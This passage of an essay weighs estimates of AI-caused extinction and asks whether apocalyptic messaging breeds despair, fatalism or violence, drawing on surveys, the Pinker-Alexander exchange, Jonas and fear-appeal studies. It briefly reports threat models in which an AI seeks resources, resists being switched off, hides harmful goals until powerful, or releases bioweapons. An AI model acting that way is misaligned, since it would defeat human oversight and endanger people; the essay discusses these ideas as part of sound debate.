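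Humanity's survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. Someone who began by thinking the estimates of 1% and 6% equally credible should then raise their confidence in the 1% estimate from 50% to about 51%.

Surveys of AI researchers include many people who have never worked on existential risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. According to Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the average to between 15% and 20%. Noahpinion adds that later, smaller surveys found similar numbers.

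About two-thirds of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey thought that good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction. Most of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones. Many respondents evidently saw a serious risk of catastrophe and were still hopeful about the future.

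Only about 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied to the survey, and worried people may have been more likely to answer. Even so, its results make it hard to attribute high estimates purely to the kind of person who joins the existential risk field. Even low estimates matter. In Jones's model, with risk aversion of 2 and no gain in lifespan, society should refuse a risk above 4.9%, so the survey's lower median of 5% would be slightly too high.

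### Counting stories

In *Are you just pessimistic?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that hearing many hopeful and many frightening stories about superintelligence is not a good reason to settle on a medium probability of disaster. They imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. Inventive writers could fill one book with stories in which this happens and another with stories in which it doesn't. The prediction would still almost certainly fail because it is so specific, unless someone powerful were trying to make it come true.

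Yudkowsky and Soares think a good future with superintelligence is unlikely, because an AI could steer towards many different outcomes and very few of them leave humans alive and well. In their view, each hopeful story describes one narrow path, and telling more of these stories doesn't make a good future more likely.

Yudkowsky and Soares are clearly right that we shouldn't judge how likely an outcome is by counting the stories that lead to it. One story may be a thousand times as probable as another, and a writer can always produce more by changing the details. Pinker would presumably agree, since he thinks long lists of disasters inflate estimates in the same way. By this rule, a researcher shouldn't raise their estimate of the probability of extinction because they thought of a tenth way for AI to kill everyone, unless it adds something to the other nine.

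It is less clear that a good outcome is as narrow as Yudkowsky and Soares say. Very few possible arrangements of metal and plastic would fly, but planes do because engineers aim for that result and test what they build. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a narrow outcome can happen when the forces in control are trying to achieve it, so their conclusion depends on their claim that current methods give developers very little control over an AI's goals.

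In 2024 the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to arguments that count possible goals. Counting possibilities would also lead us to expect AI to fail at almost everything, because most of the ways a neural network could fit its training examples would make it useless on new ones. In practice, training strongly favours the solutions that work. Supporters of Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that an AI may perform very well in training and still pursue harmful goals once it has more power. To settle this, researchers have to study how training shapes goals rather than count stories or goals.

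### Pinker and Alexander

On 20 September 2026 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate about AI, complaining that Pinker had called people like him paranoid. Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He called formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool" and suggested that bets should be about verifiable predictions instead. He apologised for any offence, but repeated that most scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are preposterous.

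Pinker's best-known argument is that people who imagine such scenarios confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but a machine that people design need not want power. He also finds it incoherent to imagine engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. In the letter he added that intelligence is not a single quantity that can grow without limit. Any intelligent system solves some problems better than others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

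Pinker takes some dangers of AI seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled agents, according to *Harvard psychologist: Hyping "AI doomsday" does not help address the risks*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight and human control. He also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them.

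Alexander answered with his own open letter, arguing that AI models have improved with each generation, that the same process will produce further generations, and that nobody has given a good reason why they should stop just short of human ability. His argument doesn't require intelligence to be a mysterious fluid, since models that are better at translation also tend to be better at writing poems and predicting political events. He cited a study in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI test scores. He compared Pinker's objection to a 2017 parody that "proved" machines could never be larger than humans because size has several dimensions, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

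Alexander also points out that in 2022 Pinker doubted larger models would overcome failures such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to two others. The next generation of models managed it easily. Since Pinker criticises forecasters for their false alarms, it is fair to count his false reassurances too.

Alexander has the stronger argument about whether AI will keep improving. But a very capable AI could still be harmless, so his argument doesn't answer Pinker's point about the desire for power. Replies to that point usually argue that AI could be dangerous without such a desire, because an AI with almost any goal might find money and computers useful for reaching it, and might resist people who tried to switch it off. Pinker's doubt about the engineers is also somewhat less convincing now that he says AI companies were more reckless than he expected.

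In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, published in November, Pinker (2026) turned to Alexander's own predictions. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three. He also helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which a superintelligent AI releases a dozen biological weapons. Pinker pointed out that 2027, which the writers had called the most likely year, was only about six weeks away. But they meant the most likely year for extremely capable AI to arrive, and they thought its arrival could easily take longer. The scenario puts the killing in mid-2030.

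Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker dismissing Alexander's odds as "moods with decimal points". Yet Pinker had compared those odds with a betting market's estimate of who would win the 2028 Republican nomination, which is also a probability of a one-time event. Traders lose money when they are wrong, and anyone can check such markets' record on thousands of other questions, whereas nobody will ever be able to check a record of predicting extinctions.

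Robbins notes, in a parody, that the two men agree on a lot. Both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and neither wants to ban it. According to IT之家, Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow it down. Someone who thinks the risk is 20% has good reason to want such an agreement, but someone who thinks it is 2% might too.

### Caution without a higher estimate

Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance of catastrophe far above 50%, but they say that someone who gets only as far as "maybe it's fifty-fifty" has more than enough reason to support strong international action. They want people to understand the argument mainly so that governments choose the right measures.

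In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when we can't tell whether a powerful technology will bring great benefits or ruin humanity, we should give the bad prognosis priority. He reasoned that evolution works in small steps, so many of them can go wrong without disaster, while modern technology takes a few enormous steps that people may be unable to reverse. Jonas allowed that people may gamble with what is their own, and sometimes with the interests of others, but he held that nobody has the right to gamble with humanity's existence. He also thought it would be unfair to mock those who raise the alarm if the disaster never comes, because they speak up to prevent it.

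Jonas's rule is about what to do, and it doesn't make the bad prognosis any more probable. An inspector who thinks a bridge has a 2% chance of collapsing may close it at once without believing that it will probably fall. She would be wrong to write 50% in her report to make sure the council listens.

Estimates of how likely a disaster is should be kept separate from judgments about how bad it would be. Suppose a precaution costs 3 units and would certainly prevent a loss of 100. It is worth buying if the probability of the disaster is above 3%. If an adviser thinks the probability is 1% but reports 5% to be on the safe side, the government will spend 3 units to prevent an expected loss of 1. Now suppose the disaster is irreversible, and people decide after reflection that this makes it as bad as a loss of 500. The precaution is then worth buying at any probability above 0.6%, so the adviser's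 real estimate of 1% is enough to justify it. If the adviser inflates the probability as well, the government counts the same reason for caution twice.

This answers part of Pinker's complaint. A researcher can recommend strong precautions because the loss would be total and permanent, while estimating a low probability and admitting that the estimate is uncertain. But if researchers who follow Jonas describe only the worst case because it matters most, listeners may reasonably think they are saying it is the most likely.

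Governments can also misuse Jonas's rule. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the United States had to treat it as a certainty in its response. Like Jonas, he separated belief from policy, and this reasoning helped justify the invasion of Iraq. Jonas could object that his rule applies only to threats to humanity's existence, which a few bombs held by a dictator or a terrorist group would not be, but a frightened government may not observe that limit.

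The rule also cannot settle the choice when both options have a bad prognosis. For example, delaying a technology might leave people without a defence they will need, while developing it might destroy them. Someone then has to compare the two dangers by estimating how likely each is.

Some estimate of probability is necessary even when only one option is dangerous. Rees discussed whether a particle collider could create a black hole or a strange form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Taken literally, Jonas's rule would forbid the experiment as soon as someone thought of this possibility. Physicists judged the danger negligible and went ahead because cosmic rays have been causing more energetic collisions on the Moon and other bodies for billions of years without destroying them.

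## Does studying or hearing about catastrophe lead to despair?

Even an accurate estimate of danger could do harm if it makes people miserable or leads them to give up. This could happen to researchers, who think about catastrophe for years, or to members of the public, who may only see a frightening headline. Evidence about one group may not apply to the other, because researchers chose the subject and can usually do something about it.

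### Researchers' own experience

People who work on existential risk describe very different reactions to it. In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*, Torres wrote that fear of the future had been "the greatest driver" of their own intellectual work. Torres also says that anxiety about collapse led David Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after a global disaster, to do important research. Others sound closer to despair. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a documentary trailer in which a speaker mentions knowing people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school".

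Testimony can't show how common either reaction is. Informal online surveys have asked effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good, about their mental health, but people choose whether to answer, which can badly distort the results. If 20% of the people in a field were depressed and they were twice as likely as their colleagues to reply, a third of the replies would come from depressed people. Surveys could also understate distress if the most distressed people have already left the field.

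Even an accurate rate of depression among people who study existential risk wouldn't show that the subject caused it. Anxious people may be more likely to choose the subject, and long hours or insecure funding can make anyone miserable, so a better study would also compare them with people in equally demanding jobs.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who are campaigners themselves, suggest in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that people in their field, AI safety, are better than most at thinking about mortal danger while remaining effective. If so, researchers' cheerfulness is poor evidence that the same ideas are harmless to everyone else.

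Expecting the worst can also be a way of coping. In 1986 the psychologists Julie Norem and Nancy Cantor described defensive pessimism, a strategy in which people who usually do well set low expectations before a test and think through what might go wrong. This gives them something useful to do with their anxiety. In their experiment, defensive pessimists who were told they would probably do well performed worse than those who received no encouragement, apparently because the reassurance interrupted their preparation.

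A researcher who spends the day listing ways for a vaccine programme to fail may be using the same strategy, and telling them to cheer up may not help. But a student soon finds out whether the preparation worked, while existential risk researchers may never find out, so they could stay anxious for years. The strategy also makes sense only for people who believe preparation can help, which excludes fatalists.

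### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to work out how to make superintelligent AI safe, but that people should still try to improve the odds so that humanity would at least die with more dignity. Readers could take the post as an April Fool's joke, but he hinted that it wasn't entirely one.

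Yudkowsky measured dignity by the logarithm of the odds of survival, so doubling the odds earns one bit of dignity, wherever they start. Raising the chance of survival from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 therefore earns about as much dignity as raising it from 50% to 67%, although the second improvement has about 1,700 times the expected value. Someone choosing between two plans from the same starting point would choose the same one under either measure, because the plan with the better chance of survival also has the better odds. But under Yudkowsky's measure, hard work can still seem worthwhile when success is very unlikely.

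He denied that dignity meant accepting death and giving up, but many readers still found the post demoralising. In a reply called "Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs", Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI security, recommended thinking like a losing card player, who works out which cards could still win the game and plays as though one of them will turn up. Alex Turner, an AI researcher, objected to using dignity points as motivation and preferred to act on his concern for the world.

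Ladish's advice carries a danger that Yudkowsky had warned about. Someone who assumes one piece of luck may then assume another, until their plans no longer fit the real world. Unlike a card player who knows what is in the deck, AI researchers don't know which developments could still save them. These replies were arguments about motivation and included no measurements of how readers felt or worked afterwards.

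### Does expecting doom make people give up?

Pinker thinks fatalism is the greatest danger of apocalyptic thinking. If humanity is "screwed", he asks, why would anyone give up the convenience of fossil fuels or urge governments to rethink their nuclear weapons policies? As evidence, he cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among people who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed that the outlook for the world was so bleak that people should concentrate on themselves and their loved ones.

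*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) reports the full results of a survey of 2,073 adults in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. 54% thought there was at least a 50% chance that our way of life would end within 100 years, and 24% thought the same about human extinction. Respondents could also agree with any number of six statements. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each statement, broken down by how likely they thought each disaster was.

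| Statement (shortened) | End of our way of life: below 50% | End of our way of life: 50% or more | Extinction: below 50% | Extinction: 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love | 42% | 52% | 44% | 60% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future | 35% | 33% | 32% | 38% |
| We face a final conflict between good and evil | 27% | 44% | 29% | 58% |
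| We need to return to traditional religious teachings | 31% | 39% | 31% | 47% |
| We need to transform our worldview and way of life | 77% | 79% | 78% | 77% |
| Hope rests with a growing global movement for a better world | 70% | 66% | 69% | 65% |

Pinker is right that a majority of the worried group, 52%, wanted to focus on looking after themselves and the people they love. But in his essay he doesn't mention that 79% of the same group thought we need to transform our way of life to create a better future. Since 52% and 79% add up to 131%, at least 31% of the group must have agreed with both statements.

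Pinker also leaves out the less worried group, 42% of whom agreed with the statement about looking after themselves, a difference of ten percentage points between the groups. He sums up the fatalist's attitude as "Eat, drink and be merry, for tomorrow we die!" The closest statement in the survey was that we should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future. People who expected our way of life to end were no more likely than others to agree with it.

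The figures for extinction give Pinker more support. People who thought extinction at least as likely as not were 16 points more likely to endorse looking after themselves, and six points more likely to say we should enjoy life now. They were no more likely than others to say we need to transform our way of life. People can also agree that "we" need to change without changing anything themselves, and Randle and Eckersley didn't ask what people had done.

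Expecting extinction also went with slightly more stress. The correlation was 0.15, so differences in one account for only about 2% of the differences in the other. The correlation between stress and expecting the end of our way of life was just 0.05. Stress correlated much more strongly, at 0.46, with worries about personal matters such as health, money and loneliness. We can't tell from these correlations what caused what. Frightening news may cause stress, but people who are already under stress may also find a frightening future easier to believe.

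People's views about who controls the outcome may matter as much as how likely they think disaster is. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* describes a study in which people who thought the end of the world was near and that humans were causing it saw more danger in economic, environmental, technological and other global threats. They also supported more extreme action against those threats, the opposite of what Pinker fears. The pattern was different among people who thought divine forces controlled the end.

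This study also compared people who already held different beliefs, so it can't show what would happen if someone changed their mind. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, experts have rarely examined how beliefs about humanity's ultimate fate affect reactions to immediate crises.

### Torres on Pinker's sources

Torres checked many of the sources behind Pinker's argument and found several problems. Pinker took the line about humanity being "screwed" from a *New York Times* article, which the first part of *A Detailed Critique of One Section* identifies as Kai Bird's review of a book about nuclear weapons. Bird was arguing that someone would probably use a nuclear weapon again, not that humanity was certain to die out.

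Torres also could not think of a notable existential risk scholar who considered extinction within the coming centuries certain. Rees gave civilisation even odds only if humanity failed to change course, and Torres compares him to a doctor who tells a patient that they have a 50% chance of dying unless they change how they live. Torres's account was fair to most of the field, but it came before "Death with Dignity", in which a well-known researcher came much closer to saying that there was no hope.

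Pinker quotes the writer Eric Zencey as saying, "There is seduction in apocalyptic thinking". Zencey told Torres that the quotation was accurate but "taken completely out of context". It came from a 1988 essay, and he didn't want people to use it to deny that the world faces an ecological disaster. Pinker had found it in a magazine article that gave no source.

Pinker also writes that a quarter of Australian children believe the world will end before they get older. He cited a website that relied on a paper, which relied on the original report. Torres notes that the same report found 44% of the children worried about the future effects of climate change, and considers it encouraging that they took a real danger seriously. Pinker repeats the journalist Gregg Easterbrook's claim that Americans are less happy than they could be because they fear collapse, but Torres could find no data to support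 it.

These are good reasons to distrust Pinker's examples, but they don't show that hearing about doom never leads to fatalism. Torres quotes Pinker's account of the 2013 survey without checking the figures. Checking them would have made a stronger objection than the origin of any quotation. In *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), published on Why Evolution Is True, Pinker replied to a related article by Torres. He complained that Torres had defended fears of AI by appealing to authority instead of answering his arguments.

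### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

Pinker's second claim is that humanity has "a finite budget of resources, brainpower and anxiety". He thinks adding exotic scenarios to a list that already includes climate change and nuclear war can only make those two seem less urgent. Psychologists call the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry the "finite pool of worry".

The COVID-19 pandemic was a natural test of this idea. If people could worry only so much, a deadly new disease should have made them less concerned about the climate. A survey of the same British people in 2019 and again in June 2020 found no drop in their concern. Another study of the pandemic, by Matthew Sisco and colleagues, found that attention to climate change fell as attention to the virus rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

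People who worry more about global problems also tend to worry more about personal ones. Randle and Eckersley asked about 23 global problems and 19 personal ones, and found a correlation of 0.49 between the two kinds of worry. Some people are more anxious than others, so this doesn't prove that a new worry never displaces an old one. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone has the same fixed amount of worry.

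Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of Pinker's claim that critics often make about AI, that talk of extinction distracts people from harms it already causes, such as discrimination and misinformation. DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, describes three online experiments in which more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks. Those who read warnings of catastrophe became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms.

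In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* criticizes her for calling extinction scenarios "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results. The phrase at least suggests that she was not trying to help the people who fear those scenarios.

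The experiments don't completely settle Pinker's claim. They compared different worries about AI, while he was thinking of climate change and nuclear war. They also measured what individuals thought after reading a short text, and a person can worry about two risks more easily than a government can fund work on both from a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction affects research funding or what regulators pay attention to.

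*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers the argument that talk of extinction creates hype about AI, which attracts investment and leads people to do less about present harms. It suggests that the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did attract investment, critics would still have to show that work on present harms receives less money or attention than it otherwise would.

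When Torres answered Pinker, the field of existential risk was too small to divert many resources from other work. Torres wrote that it produced fewer publications than the study of dung beetles. The field has grown a great deal since then, which strengthens Pinker's point about resources, but the evidence still gives little support to his point about anxiety.

### What frightening messages do

Since the 1950s, health researchers have studied fear appeals, which are messages that try to change people's behaviour by describing a threat. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists three defensive reactions that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach identified in 1953: people may stop paying attention, turn against the person who is frightening them, or avoid the subject and play down the danger.

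A later theory, the extended parallel process model, explains why one message can have opposite effects. According to *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a frightened person may try to control either the danger or the fear. A smoker who sees a picture of a diseased lung can control the danger by quitting, or the fear by deciding that the picture is propaganda. The theory predicts that people will try to control the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it.

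The evidence broadly supports this prediction. *Misinformation lingers in memory* cites an early meta-analysis by Kim Witte and Mike Allen, which found that fear appeals can change behaviour, at least when people believe they can protect themselves. A larger 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour on average. The effects were greater when the message also told people what they could do. Fear appeals also seem to work better when they ask for a single act, such as getting vaccinated, than when they ask for a lasting change of habit.

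But a message can change what people think without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals generally had favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour, and its fear appeal made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine. Fear can also backfire. In an experiment by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, pictures of sick children made people more likely to believe the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

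Specialists still disagree about whether to use fear at all. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours it, while the Drug Free Action Alliance believes it is ineffective. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, which found that messages about the benefits of preventing disease were, on average, very slightly more persuasive than messages about the harms of failing to prevent it. However, promising a health benefit such as healthy teeth is very different from presenting a vision of a flourishing civilisation.

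### Gloom and the climate

Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, compared "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change with ten other approaches, using 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one of the other approaches, people wrote a letter about their efforts to protect the climate, for a child to read in the future. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one approach or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*.

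Gloomy messages had by far the largest effect on people's willingness to share climate information on social media, raising it by 12.1% compared with the control group. The best approach for increasing support for climate policy, writing the letter, raised that support by only 2.6%.

The results were different when helping took effort. Participants could search up to eight pages of numbers for particular combinations, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed. Participants completed 5.2 pages on average. None of the approaches increased this number, and gloomy messages reduced it. These messages also lowered support for climate policies among people who had been doubtful or uncertain about climate change.

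The gloomy messages may have made people feel that planting a few trees was pointless, as Pinker would predict. Vlasceanu and colleagues consider this explanation, but some of their other results count against it. Writing to a child and appealing to people to work together also reduced tree planting, and neither is especially gloomy. The approaches that reduced planting also took the longest, so participants may have run out of time or patience. After the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches increased tree planting, but the gloomy messages did not, and some approaches still reduced it.

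Sharing a post seems unlikely to have made people feel that they had done their part, because participants who were willing to share also planted more trees, including within the group that read the gloomy messages.

If gloomy messages are generally better at spreading than at motivating people, the public may see far more of them than is useful. A campaigner who judges messages by how often people share them would then choose the wrong ones. But practical advice doesn't always work either. In another large comparison of messages, *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, telling people the size of their own carbon footprints did not change their behaviour.

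### From climate and health to extinction

These results carry over to extinction only partly. Getting vaccinated directly reduces a person's own risk of disease, but no similar step protects an individual from nuclear war. Even Shulman and Thornley's programme of prevention would lower each American's risk of death only slightly, and only a government could afford it. Most people can respond only by voting, campaigning, giving money or changing careers, and they will rarely know whether it helped. Health research therefore suggests that warnings of extinction will often lack the clear and effective course of action that makes fear useful.

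Climate change is a closer comparison, because addressing it also requires many people to act together. But most people in Vlasceanu and colleagues' study already believed in climate change, and many have seen floods or heatwaves. Nobody has seen humanity go extinct, so people may find a warning about it implausible as well as frightening.

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers attribute this last result to people's reluctance to think about death, poor grasp of exponential growth, and lack of personal experience of such a catastrophe.

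The third explanation fits Trippenbach and colleagues' own evidence better than the first. They report that people searched for news about AI regulation much more often after stories appeared about a teenager who killed himself following conversations with a chatbot. Those stories were also about death, but parents could easily imagine such a death. Trippenbach and colleagues also accept that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, affected public opinion and policy, and explain that millions of people at the time remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. So a threat to all of humanity can move people to act if it seems real to them.

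Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, and they tested mobilisation rather than despair. Someone may ignore a message about extinction because they feel hopeless, but also because they think it is nonsense or have more urgent problems. The test took place before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and such news could make the danger easier to imagine.

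Researchers could compare hope with fear directly by randomly giving people a frightening account of extinction, a hopeful account of the future, or both, then measuring their mood and actions several weeks later. Without such evidence, programmes that promote hopeful visions of the future depend on a reasonable guess about what motivates people. Hopeful messages might cheer people up without making them work harder to prevent a disaster.

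### Does apocalyptic language encourage violence?

Despair could also make people dangerous. McCabe (2018), in *It's not as bad as you think*, reports Pinker's view that believing in decline leads to radicalism as well as fatalism. People who think their institutions are beyond repair may be open to calls to "burn the empire to the ground". Both reactions are possible, but Pinker doesn't explain who will become radical and who will become fatalistic.

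In April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and then tried to break into the company's headquarters. According to Abrams, the suspect had earlier told podcast reporters that AI "would likely lead to the end of the human race". Abrams also says he wrote a manifesto that included a list of AI leaders to kill.

Abrams argues that apocalyptic talk about AI, much of it from the industry's leaders, may be making such violence more likely. People who think the end is near may take greater risks and feel that ordinary moral rules no longer apply. Abrams's other examples include the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths. Their leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. An older example is Ted Kaczynski, whose bombing campaign against modern technology lasted nearly twenty years.

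The attack on Altman's home shows that someone who fears extinction can turn to violence, but not that warnings about AI caused the attack, since a person inclined to violence might have found another motive. Kaczynski began his campaign in 1978, long before existential risk research was a field. A list of attackers with apocalyptic beliefs also omits everyone who holds similar beliefs and attacks nobody. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said we are living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and hardly any of them commit political violence.

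However, an effect too small to measure could still get people killed. Suppose 100 million people hear a warning, and it raises each person's chance of attacking someone that year from one in 100 million to two in 100 million. On average, this would cause one extra attack. No survey or experiment could detect such a small change, so the lack of statistical evidence is not very reassuring.

Surveys can at least measure attitudes that might precede violence. In Randle and Eckersley's study, 58% of people who put the chance of extinction at 50% or more believed in a final conflict between good and evil, twice the share among everyone else. The study described by UBC Psychology found that people who expect a man-made apocalypse soon are more willing to support extreme action. But extreme action can include strict laws as well as violence, and most people who support it will never do anything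 illegal.

Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and rely on facts instead of fear. This is sensible advice against exaggeration, but it is less helpful to someone who sincerely believes that AI will probably kill everyone, because even a calm, accurate account of that belief will frighten people. Someone who believes this can still explain why violence would be wrong and why it would fail, since other people would keep building AI after an attack on one executive. In "Death with Dignity", Yudkowsky considered whether speaking plainly was unwise because it might drive fools to desperation, and he chose to do so anyway.
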